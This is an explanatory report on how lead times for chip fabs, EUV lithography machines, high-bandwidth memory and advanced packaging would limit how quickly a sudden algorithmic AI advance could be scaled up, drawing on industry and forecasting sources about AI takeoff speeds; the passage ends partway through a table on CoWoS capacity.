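# How physical lead times limit the exploitation of a sudden AI advance

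## What is a physical lead time, and how could it limit a sudden AI advance?

Modern AI systems run on specialized chips, which developers install by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centers, large buildings with their own cooling and electrical equipment. Training a model and generating its answers both take time on these chips. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more hardware, and a better algorithm can be put to use much faster than new hardware.

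A developer that finds a better algorithm can copy it to all its machines within hours and offer the result to customers over the internet soon afterwards. Adding hardware takes longer because it has to be made in factories. TSMC (2026), the Taiwanese company that makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced processors, told investors in April that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up production.

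A *capability jump* is a sudden gain from better algorithms, rather than more hardware, that makes AI far more capable or lets it do the same work with far less computing. Its discoverers could use it immediately on the machines they already had, but to go further they would need to wait for more machines.

### The basic terms

A *lead time* is the time from a firm decision or order to usable output. When Meta expanded a research cluster by 10,000 Nvidia chips, the lead time was six months, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI. *Cycle time* is only the time that one unit spends in production in an existing factory. For a silicon wafer, the disc on which a factory prints chips, the Semiconductor Industry Association gave an average of about 12 weeks in 2021, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. The *ramp*, which is what TSMC's "one to two years"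 refers to, is the period after a factory opens in which its output, and the share of its chips that work, rise to the planned level.

How quickly a customer can get a new order depends on whether the factory has idle machines. If it does, the order takes one cycle time, which is a matter of months. If every machine is busy, the customer must outbid another customer or wait for new capacity, which takes the full lead time plus the time to ramp up production.

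Speeding up one of these quantities does not necessarily speed up the others. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives the example of the calculations used to make photomasks, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern. Nvidia, TSMC and the software company Synopsys reported making some of these calculations 40 to 60 times faster, but wafers still spend just as long in the machines. Similarly, a factory may finish more wafers each week without finishing any individual wafer sooner.

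Two further terms describe the hardware that would already exist or be on the way when a jump came. The *installed base* is the stock of AI chips already running in data centers, such as the more than 100,000 in Colossus, a cluster built by Elon Musk's company xAI. The *committed pipeline* is capacity that somebody has already ordered or begun to build, and it arrives whether or not a jump happens. Liu reported in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that TSMC would build another factory for its 3-nanometer process in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028. A jump next month would not by itself bring that date forward, but the factory would already be planned.

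*Effective compute* is physical computing power multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. In Tom Davidson's model of AI progress, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, doubling the quality of AI software doubles effective compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's stock of computing power was growing about 2.2-fold a year, a pace at which a tenfold increase takes roughly three years. An algorithm that cut the computing needed for a given task to a tenth would provide the same increase in effective compute for that task on the day the company installed it.

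### From wafer to powered server

To design an AI chip, engineers specify the circuit, test it in simulation and send the factory files with its exact layout. This takes a year or longer for a leading chip, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. The factory uses the files to make photomasks, then builds up the circuit on a wafer layer by layer. It deposits material, prints a pattern on it with light and etches away the rest, over hundreds of steps. Finally, it cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies.

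AI processors need data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so they use *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which is made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. HBM consists of stacked memory chips connected by wires that run vertically through the silicon. *Advanced packaging* joins the memory to the processor. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the processor dies and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon that links them with short, dense connections. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip widely used in 2023 and 2024, has one processor die with six memory stacks around it.

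After packaging, technicians test the chip at extreme temperatures and voltages. Manufacturers mount it on a circuit board, put several boards into a server and slide the servers into racks. Optical links turn electrical signals into light and send it through glass fiber, so that thousands of servers can work on one job. In the data center, transformers lower the grid's high voltage to a level the equipment can use, and cooling systems carry off the heat.

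Some production steps happen in parallel, while others must happen in order. Epoch AI estimates that factories make a chip's processor dies about 16 weeks before it ships and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. Most of the processors for chips shipping in the next four months are therefore already in production, so a sudden AI advance tomorrow could change who receives those chips but could hardly change how many there are.

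Because a finished system needs every one of these parts, a single missing part can stop the whole line. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites OECD figures that making semiconductors takes more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialized chemicals. The *binding constraint* is the input whose shortage limits total output at a given time, so adding more of any other input doesn't increase output. A manufacturer with a thousand processors but enough memory for six hundred can ship only six hundred AI chips, and buying more processors wouldn't raise that number.

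The component that most limits AI chip production can change over time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory replaced it during 2025 as TSMC added packaging lines. Processor wafers were also scarce, but they limited AI less because phones, personal computers and networking equipment used most of them, so AI companies could get more by paying more. Nearly all high-bandwidth memory already went to AI, so there were no other buyers to outbid, and a shortage like that ends only when manufacturers build new capacity.

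### Where the clock starts and stops

Published lead times are hard to compare because they start and end at different points. A chip factory's lead time can be measured from the permit, the groundbreaking or the order for machines, and it can end with the completed building, the first chips for sale or full output. TSMC's figure is two to three years for the building, or three to five including the production ramp. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for a new leading-edge factory is four to five years. These figures agree more closely than they seem to, because Epoch AI includes permits and other work before construction and stops counting somewhere between the first chips and full capacity. In a footnote, Epoch AI calls its starting point, when investors can credibly signal that they will pay, "fairly vague".

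A factory's lead time can differ by more than a year depending on whether it ends at the finished building or at volume production. TSMC had finished constructing its second Arizona factory by April 2026, but planned volume production there only for the second half of 2027. Counting from a public announcement can also make a lead time look too short. That same month, TSMC announced a 3-nanometer factory in Tainan (not the one in Liu's report), with volume production due in the first half of 2027. That is at most 15 months after the announcement, less than TSMC's own minimum for construction alone, presumably because some of the work was done before the announcement.

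Published lead times for data centers are hard to compare because they measure different spans. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) measures from planning to grid connection, and its longest figures are ten years, for Amsterdam and Tokyo. xAI built Colossus in 122 days. The gap is partly due to place and urgency, but also to the fact that the 122 days cover only construction. Epoch AI uses "lead time" for the span from planning a new AI model to releasing it, including any construction the model requires.

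### Three uses of a jump

A developer with a sudden advance could run more copies of its model, train a better one, or have the AI act on the physical world. Hardware delays affect each of these differently.

The quickest way to exploit a sudden AI advance is to run more copies of the model. If a new algorithm does the same work with a tenth of the computing, the developer can immediately do ten times as much work on the chips already installed. If instead the model can do new things but needs the same computing per answer, those chips can run no more copies than before, though demand may soar. Growth then depends on deliveries, first of chips already in production and later of chips from factories not yet built.

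Some uses need few copies, however. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three stages that forecasters often treat as one: a capability exists, people use it widely, and society measurably changes. They point out that a dangerous capability, such as one in cyberattack or biological research, can have consequences before it is widely used. Long lead times limit the number of copies, so they protect only weakly against harms that a few copies could do.

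*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates that training a better leading model takes about three months. Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less time. Hardware limits the size of the training run and the number of experiments beforehand. A developer short of chips can take some away from serving its customers. In 2025, Epoch AI expected that this would let labs keep enlarging their training runs fivefold a year for another one to two years, even if growth in their total stock of chips slowed. But a lab has a limited number of chips to move, and moving them leaves fewer for other uses. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast labs might choose to develop AI, treats all of a lab's uses of compute as competing for the same chips. These uses can also help one another, because copies of an AI model running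 today may do research that helps design the lab's next model. How far that process could go on fixed hardware is disputed.

The longest delays come from acting in the physical world. An AI can direct existing people and machines, but to do more it needs additional robots, machine tools, factories and electricity. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, estimated how quickly these could multiply if AI could do all human cognitive work. Binder used US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could grow by reinvesting its output in new capacity. The calculated doubling time for output was about one year, or well under two years with construction delays included.

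That rate is the maximum, for an economy that reinvests everything it can. Reinvesting half would stretch the doubling time to 20 months. The rate also describes an economy that is already automated. Binder's separate model of the transition starts from today's economy, which has few autonomous robots and too few machine tools to make many more. In that model, total production takes several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation takes about four. Although Binder expects explosive growth and assumes away most of the political obstacles, the existing stock of machines still limits growth in the model for the first few years.

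### Two meanings of takeoff speed

Writers on AI call the rapid change that might follow human-level systems a *takeoff*. Sarma and colleagues describe two ways of measuring its speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. This would take decades or centuries in a slow takeoff, months or years in a moderate one, and minutes to days in a fast one. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures AI's effect on the economy, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

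"Slow" growth in this second sense would still be startlingly fast, since doubling in four years means an increase of about 19 percent a year. A slower doubling may not always come first, either. AI Impacts, a research group, searched estimates of past world output for breaks in Christiano's pattern and found two apparent cases. One was between 4000 and 3000 BC, a period for which any output figure is a rough guess.

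AI's capabilities and its effects can grow at different speeds. Capabilities might improve quickly inside a laboratory while the economy changes slowly, or everyone might quickly adopt a series of modest improvements. Lead times directly slow the growth of effects, at least where those effects need many chips or machines. They slow the growth of capabilities only to the extent that better AI requires more hardware, and the main views of takeoff disagree about how much it does.

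On the gradual view, AI will speed up AI research a little before it speeds it up a lot, and companies will release each improvement before the next arrives, so going from human-level to far-superhuman AI will take years. On the rapid view, systems that automate AI research could compress years of progress into months or weeks, perhaps before outsiders noticed. On the persistent-bottleneck view, hardware, data or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would slow progress, and a decade or more might separate automated research from superintelligence. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a formula for the hardware version of this view, in which adding AI researchers to a fixed number of chips speeds up progress, but never past a ceiling. Critics reply that highly capable systems would find ways around such limits.

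How much new hardware could arrive in time depends on how long the takeoff lasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of 1.5 years between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outdoes top experts at almost every cognitive task. This estimate of the takeoff in capability assumes that labs divide their computing as usual and face no regulation. TSMC needs more than 1.5 years to build a factory, so a plant ordered on the first day would not produce any chips before the takeoff ended. The whole takeoff would run on the installed base plus whatever the committed pipeline delivered in those 18 months. If the persistent-bottleneck view is right and the process takes a decade or more, chipmakers would have time to build a factory, ramp it up, and then repeat the process with another.

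## How long does it take to make more advanced processor chips?

How fast chipmakers could respond to a jump in AI capabilities depends on what they already have. A chipmaker can give AI chips a larger share of the output from machines already running and ship the extra chips in five to eight months. Installing more machines in a finished building with spare space takes more than a year. A new factory takes three to five years to reach full output, according to TSMC.

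AI chips are made with only a few manufacturing processes. Chipmakers label each generation of process with a length in nanometers. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more circuitry into the same area, though the number no longer measures any part of the chip. The leading AI chips of 2024 and 2025 were made with processes from the 3-nanometer family and the 5-nanometer family, which includes the process TSMC markets as 4-nanometer. Makers of phones, laptops and network switches use the same processes, so they compete with AI companies for wafers.

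### Existing production lines

An advanced process takes 14 to 20 weeks to turn a blank wafer into a finished one, on the Semiconductor Industry Association's figures, and a finished wafer is still some way from being a chip that anyone can install. In the methodology for its data on chip components, Epoch AI allows about ten more weeks, with a range of 8 to 14, before the finished product ships. Technicians spend one to four weeks testing the wafer and cutting it up, and then packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight. The two stages add up to between 22 and 34 weeks, which is where the five to eight months come from. (Epoch AI's other estimate, that factories make the dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships, seems to count from a point partway through the wafer's time in the factory.)

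Anyone who wants many more AI chips quickly has to take wafers from other products. A factory that already has the photomasks for an AI chip can print more wafers of it and fewer of a phone processor without new machines, as long as both chips use the same process.

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 11 percent of the world's 3- and 5-nanometer wafers for their AI chips in 2024 and 2025, or around 700,000 of some 6.3 million. Epoch AI estimated the total by dividing TSMC's quarterly revenue from each process by a likely price per wafer (about $20,000 for 3-nanometer) and adding roughly a tenth for other manufacturers. By this estimate, output rose from about 470,000 wafers in the first quarter of 2024 to nearly 1.1 million in the last quarter of 2025. If the rest of the wafers had gone to AI, and there had been enough packaging and memory, the four companies could have made about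 nine times as many chips without new production lines.

That reserve shrank quickly in 2026. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) report in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that all the main families of AI chip moved to the 3-nanometer process at about the same time. Nvidia went from Blackwell, made on a 4-nanometer process, to Rubin, and Google and Amazon moved their own designs too. The central processors and network chips that accompany AI chips in servers also use 3-nanometer wafers. They estimate that AI-related chips would take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027.

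If AI uses 60 percent of 3-nanometer wafers, giving it the rest would raise its supply by about two thirds. If it uses 86 percent, the gain would be about a sixth. The drop from a possible ninefold increase looks steeper than it was, because the 11 percent figure covers only four companies' AI chips on two process families, while the 60 percent figure covers one family and includes supporting chips. Nvidia was also still shipping more Blackwell than Rubin chips in 2026, and Blackwell is made on older lines where AI has a smaller share. But the newest AI chips, which do the most computation per unit of electricity, are made on lines with few other products left to displace.

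Phones are the largest of those products. Chiam and colleagues estimate that smartphone makers will account for 437,000 wafers at 3 nanometers in 2026. Moving a quarter of these to AI would yield about 700,000 more Rubin chips, or 1.5 million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, its in-house AI chips. The industry often measures AI hardware by the electric power it draws, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimated in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that a gigawatt of data centers full of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 3-nanometer wafers. At that rate, a quarter of the phone wafers would supply two gigawatts and all of them about eight. Patel expected the United States alone to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026. Making AI chips in place of every advanced phone chip would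 therefore add noticeably to the supply but fall far short of doubling it, and even that increase would require memory makers and packaging lines to keep up.

Wafers do not simply go to the highest bidder. Patel said TSMC was not raising its prices and preferred to give capacity to central processors over AI chips because it expected central processors to bring steadier growth. Customers also secured wafers by committing early, and Nvidia placed non-cancellable orders well before Google and Amazon did.

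Google's experience in 2025 shows how quickly spare chip-making capacity can run out. By Patel's account, early in the third quarter Google asked TSMC for more TPUs several times within six weeks, and planned output rose significantly, largely so that Google could sell the chips to the AI company Anthropic. When Google's own AI products took off a few months later, it asked for more again. TSMC answered that it was sold out and could perhaps find another 5 to 10 percent for 2026, with larger additions only in 2027. Patel pieced this account together from wafer orders and data center contracts and called it his own narrative, so the details may be wrong, but it fits later reporting. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September 2026 that TSMC's two newest processes were still short of capacity, that Nvidia and Apple held most of it, and that Amazon had recently won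 a larger share of the 3-nanometer lines.

### Adding machines to an existing building

A chipmaker that has no spare wafers to move can install more machines. Hundreds of machines work on each wafer, and the hardest to obtain is the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints a chip's finest layers with light of a very short wavelength. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes it. Shipping one requires 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes. According to Patel, ASML assembles and tests each machine at its own plant, takes it apart for shipping, then rebuilds and retests it in the customer's factory, a process that takes many months.

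TSMC's second factory in Arizona gives some idea of the total time. The building was ready by April 2026. On the company's October earnings call, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that workers were moving machines in and that volume production would begin in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of plan (transcribed in 张 2026, *台积电法说会*). The gap between a finished building and volume production is therefore at least 15 months, even though TSMC had strong reasons to hurry. Output then takes more time to reach its full level.

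In 2026 there was also very little finished space for machines. Chips are made in cleanrooms, halls with heavily filtered air, because a speck of dust can ruin a circuit. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that TSMC had run short of cleanroom space and would be unable for two years to add enough capacity to meet demand. They attribute the shortage to late investment. The AI building boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital investment did not pass its previous peak until 2025. If TSMC had built more empty cleanrooms in 2023, it could have filled them in 2026.

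TSMC has also increased output from its existing factories. Chiam and colleagues expected it to run its 3-nanometer lines above their official capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by sending some layers of the work to other factories. On the October call, Wei said TSMC was also converting 5-nanometer machines in Taiwan to 3-nanometer work and shifting capacity between the 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer processes. Conversion needs no new building, but a machine that switches to 3-nanometer wafers stops making 5-nanometer ones, including those that become Blackwell chips.

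Upgrading existing machines has an advantage over adding new ones, since a faster machine takes up no more floor space. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that ASML's sales from servicing and upgrading machines customers already own were €3.29 billion, about a third more than two quarters earlier. That figure includes routine maintenance, so it is only a rough indicator of extra output. Nordqvist also notes that a faster lithography machine helps little unless the steps before and after it also speed up.

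A newer process can free space on an older one. TSMC began volume production on its 2-nanometer process in late 2025 and expects annual capacity on that family to more than double in 2027. Patel said in March that the process suited only phone chips so far. As phone chips move to it, they free 3-nanometer wafers for AI, which accounts for part of the rise to 86 percent. A sudden AI advance would benefit from this shift, but the shift would still follow the schedule that chipmakers set years earlier.

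### Building a new factory

The broadest evidence on new chip factories, or *fabs*, comes from *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers all 635 new-site projects in an industry database that started construction after the beginning of 1990 and reached production by the end of 2020. On average, they took 682 days, a little under two years, to go from the start of construction to production. Japan was fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea at 620, Taiwan at 654 and the Americas at 736.

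By contrast, in *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, Herbert Blaschitz, chief technology officer of the chip-factory builder Exyte, put the average in Taiwan at 19 months and said that the United States can take twice as long, or 38 months. Blaschitz was promoting a planning method that Exyte sells to shorten such projects, and "can take" describes a slow case more than a typical one. Even so, the two sources disagree less than they appear to, because they time different things.

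| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerWey, 1990–2020 | Start of construction | Start of production | 654 days (21 months) | 736 days (24 months), all the Americas |
| VerWey, 2010–2020 | Start of construction | Start of production | 642 days (21 months) | 918 days (30 months) |
| Exyte | Permits and design | Handover of the building | 19 months | Up to 38 months |

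Exyte counts the time from permits and design until the builder hands over the factory. VerWey counts from the start of construction until the owner has installed machines and started making chips. Exyte's figure is shorter than VerWey's for Taiwan, where permits come quickly, and longer for the United States, where permits and preparation take more time than installing machines and starting production.

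The long-run averages also hide a slowdown in American construction. The American factories VerWey counted took 665 days on average in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, while Taiwan's times rose and then fell back. In the 2010s, American factories took about nine months longer than Taiwanese ones, measured from the start of construction. Exyte puts the gap at 19 months. If both are right, roughly ten months of the American delay comes before construction starts, but this is only suggestive because the two sources cover different projects. VerWey attributes the delay to regulation. A factory needs separate permits for many of the specialized chemicals and gases it uses, as well as a large, seismically quiet site with reliable water and electricity, and federal, state and local agencies can each add to the wait.

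VerWey's averages are an imperfect guide to how long a modern AI chip factory takes to start production. They cover plants of every kind, including many that made simple chips, and exclude extensions to existing sites, which is how Samsung and TSMC often grow. Size seems to matter less than one might expect, since the largest projects in the data, which could process at least 100,000 wafers a month, averaged 655 to 731 days depending on the region. More importantly, the averages leave out the ramp to planned output, which accounts for TSMC's additional one to two years. VerWey counts a factory as in production once it starts making chips, so a chipmaker that matched the historical average would still be delivering only a fraction of its planned volume at that point.

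TSMC has two factories in Arizona that are far enough along to compare with their original schedules. It announced the first in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it moved the date to 2025, blaming a shortage of skilled workers to install the equipment, but it started volume production in the last quarter of 2024. In December 2022 it said that it had started building the second, for the 3-nanometer process, and expected production in 2026. In January 2024 it delayed that to 2027 or 2028. As of October 2026, the expected date was the third quarter of 2027, at least half a year later than originally planned.

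TSMC's first Arizona factory took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production, and the second will have taken more than four and a half if it starts production on schedule. Both fit Epoch AI's estimate of four to five years for a new leading-edge factory. The second has not gone faster, even though TSMC already had a site, a workforce and local suppliers. TSMC may have partly chosen this pace, because a chipmaker can slow a project when it doubts demand. If so, these times overstate how long an urgent project would take.

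Taiwan is faster, but perhaps not by as much as TSMC's announcements suggest. The Tainan factory TSMC announced in October 2026 is due to start volume production 15 to 20 months later. Like the one announced in April, it must have had a head start, most likely a site or building that TSMC had begun for another purpose. TSMC does not normally add capacity to a process that has reached its target, and the new plant was a response to demand that exceeded its plans.

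The Tainan plant is a small part of what TSMC has committed to build. Wei said on the October call that the company had nearly 20 factories under construction worldwide. TSMC plans 13 factories for advanced processes and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six more abroad. The 3-nanometer projects are the two in Tainan, one in Arizona, and a second factory in Japan that should start volume production in 2028. If a jump came in December 2026, these 3-nanometer factories would supply nearly all the growth in 3-nanometer capacity until at least the end of 2028.

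Companies could prepare for a jump by building factory shells and leaving them empty. VerWey puts the building at 20 to 40 percent of a factory's total cost, and Exyte attributes over 80 percent to equipment, so the building is the cheaper part on either estimate. Exyte advises chipmakers to build ahead of demand, mainly to avoid competing for construction workers. An empty shell would cut the wait from years to the 15 months or so that Arizona's machines are taking, though the owner would still need to get the machines.

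### The ceiling from lithography machines

Over the longer run, the supply of EUV machines may limit AI chip production even if chipmakers build all the factories they want. Patel argued in the March interview that by 2028 or 2029, cleanrooms will have caught up and ASML, which makes the machines, will be the binding constraint.

By one estimate, a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips requires about 55,000 wafers made on the 3-nanometer process, 6,000 on the 5-nanometer process and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each 3-nanometer wafer goes through lithography about 70 times, and about 20 of those passes use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so the 55,000 wafers need about 1.1 million EUV passes. The 5-nanometer and memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million.

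Patel assumed that an EUV machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it completes 75 × 8,760 × 0.9, or about 590,000 passes. Making a gigawatt of chips a year takes 2 million passes, which requires about 3.4 machines. Patel rounded this to 3.5.

Finally, he estimated that the world had 250 to 300 machines in early 2026 and that ASML would ship 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030. If shipments in 2028 and 2029 fall in between, there will be roughly 700 machines in 2030. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, they could make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked of adding a gigawatt a week by then, or 52 gigawatts a year, which is about a quarter of that maximum.

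By the same arithmetic, EUV machines are not the bottleneck today. The 250 to 300 machines that existed in early 2026 could support 70 to 85 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else, several times the 20 gigawatts that Patel expected the United States to add that year. They also make chips for phones, computers and ordinary memory, and AI chip production can grow for a while by taking machine time from those products. The number of machines will start to limit that growth when little of this time is left to take.

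This estimate is sensitive to its assumptions, some of which Patel simplified on purpose. It equals the number of machines, times the share of their time that goes to AI, times the number of passes each completes in a year, divided by the number of passes required per gigawatt. The table below changes one input at a time, starting from 275 machines at the beginning of 2026 and 3.5 machines per gigawatt.

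| Case | Machines | AI chips per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's case, all machine time to AI | about 700 | 200 GW |
| Machines delivered by the end of 2029 only | about 610 | 175 GW |
| AI gets half the machine time | about 700 | 100 GW |
| Each machine handles 50 percent more wafers | about 700 | 300 GW |
| ASML's plan to 2028, then no growth | about 755 | 215 GW |
| ASML's plan to 2028, then 30 percent growth a year | about 865 | 245 GW |

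Leaving out 2030 deliveries gives a closer estimate of what factories could produce in 2030, because machines that arrive that year take months to install. The share of production that goes to AI matters more than this choice, and it depends on how much people still want phones and computers when chips are scarce. Patel treated 100 percent as a theoretical maximum. A share of three quarters, which is below the share of 3-nanometer wafers that Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take in 2027, would leave 150 gigawatts.

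Faster machines could raise the ceiling the most. Patel ignored improvements in the machines for simplicity, but he also said that ASML has more than doubled their capabilities over the years and is raising the power of the light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. A stronger source exposes wafers faster, but it would not double the output of the whole fleet, because many of the machines in use in 2030 will be old ones that ASML can only partly upgrade. A gain of 50 percent by 2030 is plausible but optimistic.

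ASML's own plans have since overtaken Patel's forecast of its output, though they barely change the answer. In its July 2026 results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65 low-NA EUV machines, the standard type. It planned 30 percent more for 2027 and was studying another 30 percent for 2028. That works out at 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, the same figures that Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* gives. ASML would reach in 2028 a rate that Patel did not expect before 2030. But each year's deliveries add only a modest amount to a stock of several hundred, so if output then stayed at 110 a year, the ceiling in 2030 would rise by less than a tenth. (The plan leaves out the newer high-NA machines, which print finer detail. TSMC does not intend to start using those until 2030.)

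By October ASML was exploring a larger capacity increase for 2028. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, as expecting the supply already planned for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of customers' demand. Some customers were asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, and in September ASML had begun building a second large campus in Eindhoven. Nordqvist notes, though, that interest in future orders may not lead to sales, and customers can still cut their forecasts before the machines arrive.

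It is uncertain how much faster ASML could expand production if it tried. Patel gave two quite different reasons for its slowness. One was that ASML and its suppliers, having lived through many booms and busts, did not believe demand would reach anything like 200 gigawatts a year. ASML's plans now go well beyond what he forecast in March, so disbelief evidently explained some of the slowness, and an AI advance that impressed everyone would presumably remove more of that disbelief.

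The other reason was the machine itself, and money would do less to change that. Its light source comes from San Diego and one of its two moving stages from Connecticut, while the other stage and the optics come from Europe. The light source hits each droplet of tin with a laser three times. The German company Zeiss makes the optics, which consist of about 18 mirrors per machine, each with many thin layers that have to be almost flawless. Patel guessed that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and that training more takes a long time. The machine also depends on more than ten thousand other suppliers. Price is clearly not what limits production, because AI companies could pay several times the current price if that would bring more machines. The 3.5 machines needed for a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt itself costs about $50 billion.

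Patel's interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, objected that chipmakers might also get around the ceiling by going back to older processes. Before EUV, factories printed fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and Chinese chipmakers still make 7-nanometer chips this way. At the same numerical precision, a recent Nvidia chip does only about three times as many calculations per second as the A100, a 7-nanometer chip from 2020. Part of that gain comes from better design, which a new 7-nanometer chip could copy. If the world has as many 7-nanometer wafers as 3-nanometer ones, as he supposed, and each provides half as much computing, they might add another 50 or 100 gigawatts a year.

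Dylan Patel replied that comparing chips by raw calculation speed understates the loss from using an older process. A large model runs on many chips at once; the Chinese company DeepSeek spread one of its models over 160. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second inside a chip, around one terabyte a second between chips in the same rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. An older process puts less circuitry on each chip, so the model has to be spread over more chips and more of its data crosses the slow links. As evidence, he cited a roughly twentyfold difference in performance between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations when serving DeepSeek's model at 100 tokens (word fragments) a second.

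The comparison between Hopper and Blackwell does not quite support the point. Patel said both chips use the same generation of process, so the twentyfold gain came from design and networking. The gain shows that calculation speed is a poor measure of performance, but it does not show how much performance a new 7-nanometer design would lose, and Patel accepted that some of the improvements could carry over. He also granted that chip companies might turn to older production lines if computing became valuable enough to justify the extra cost and power, and a sudden AI advance could make it that valuable.

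Older lines still offer less spare capacity than the interviewer's guess implies. TSMC already shifts capacity between its 7-nanometer lines and newer ones. DUV machines are also in short supply. ASML planned for about 130 of the advanced immersion type in 2026 and wanted to raise that by 30 percent in 2027, just as with EUV. An AI chip made on an old process also needs high-bandwidth memory, and memory makers use EUV machines too. In Patel's calculation, the memory and 5-nanometer wafers together account for nearly half of the 2 million passes.

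Chips do more work per watt with each generation, so a ceiling in gigawatts does not put a fixed limit on computing either. Two hundred gigawatts of the chips on sale in 2030 would do considerably more work than 200 gigawatts of Rubin chips. The ceiling does limit the response to an unexpected rise in demand. ASML already expects to fall short of its customers' orders in 2027 and 2028. If a chipmaker ordered more machines after a jump in December 2026, ASML could deliver most of them before 2029 only by making another customer wait.

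## How fast can advanced chip packaging expand?

Advanced packaging has already been through a severe shortage and a rush to build, so it gives some idea of how quickly money can relieve a bottleneck. TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, its version of advanced packaging, grew from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to perhaps 130,000 at the end of 2026. Demand also grew, and TSMC's customers were still short of packaging in autumn 2026.

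### What CoWoS does

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of assembly. TSMC starts with an *interposer*, a thin layer of very fine wiring made on a round wafer. In the original version, this layer is solid silicon with vertical connections running through it. Machines place processor dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory side by side on the interposer, and microscopic solder bumps join them to its wiring. TSMC then cuts the wafer into modules and mounts each one on a *substrate*, a small multilayered board that spreads the connections far enough apart to attach to an ordinary circuit board. Technicians then test the finished package. CoWoS capacity figures count interposer wafers, not the wafers that carry the processors.

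A failed package can ruin the processor and memory already attached to it, so the share of packages that work matters. In August 2026, Jun He, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, said that this share was above 98 percent for the company's largest current packages and as high as 99 percent for some products. His figures were reported in *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. Fewer failures could therefore add only a percent or two to output, so growth has to come from more packaging lines.

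Ordinary packaging can't replace advanced packaging because its wires are too wide and too far apart. Each memory stack exchanges data with the processor over a thousand or more wires, and an AI chip needs several terabytes a second from its stacks combined. *谁在抢CoWoS？*, an explainer from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, puts the resulting data rate at tens of times that of conventional memory. A designer could avoid advanced packaging by using conventional memory, but the chip would be much slower.

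Most AI chips now use a variant called CoWoS-L. It replaces the single large piece of silicon with an organic layer that contains small silicon bridges only where neighboring dies need to exchange data. This version costs less, warps less and leaves room for more memory.

### Three years of expansion

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so every figure comes from analysts, investors or equipment suppliers. Epoch AI collected year-end estimates from TrendForce, the trade site SemiWiki and the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES. Later reports gave higher figures for 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cites investors quoted in Taiwan's *Economic Daily News* who expected 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month. Analysts at the Japanese bank Mizuho raised their forecast from 120,000 to 140,000. For 2027, equipment makers told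 DIGITIMES that TSMC's target was about 200,000, which they took to be a minimum, according to Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a Chinese repost of the story.

| Year-end | Wafers a month | Estimated by | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | SemiWiki | |
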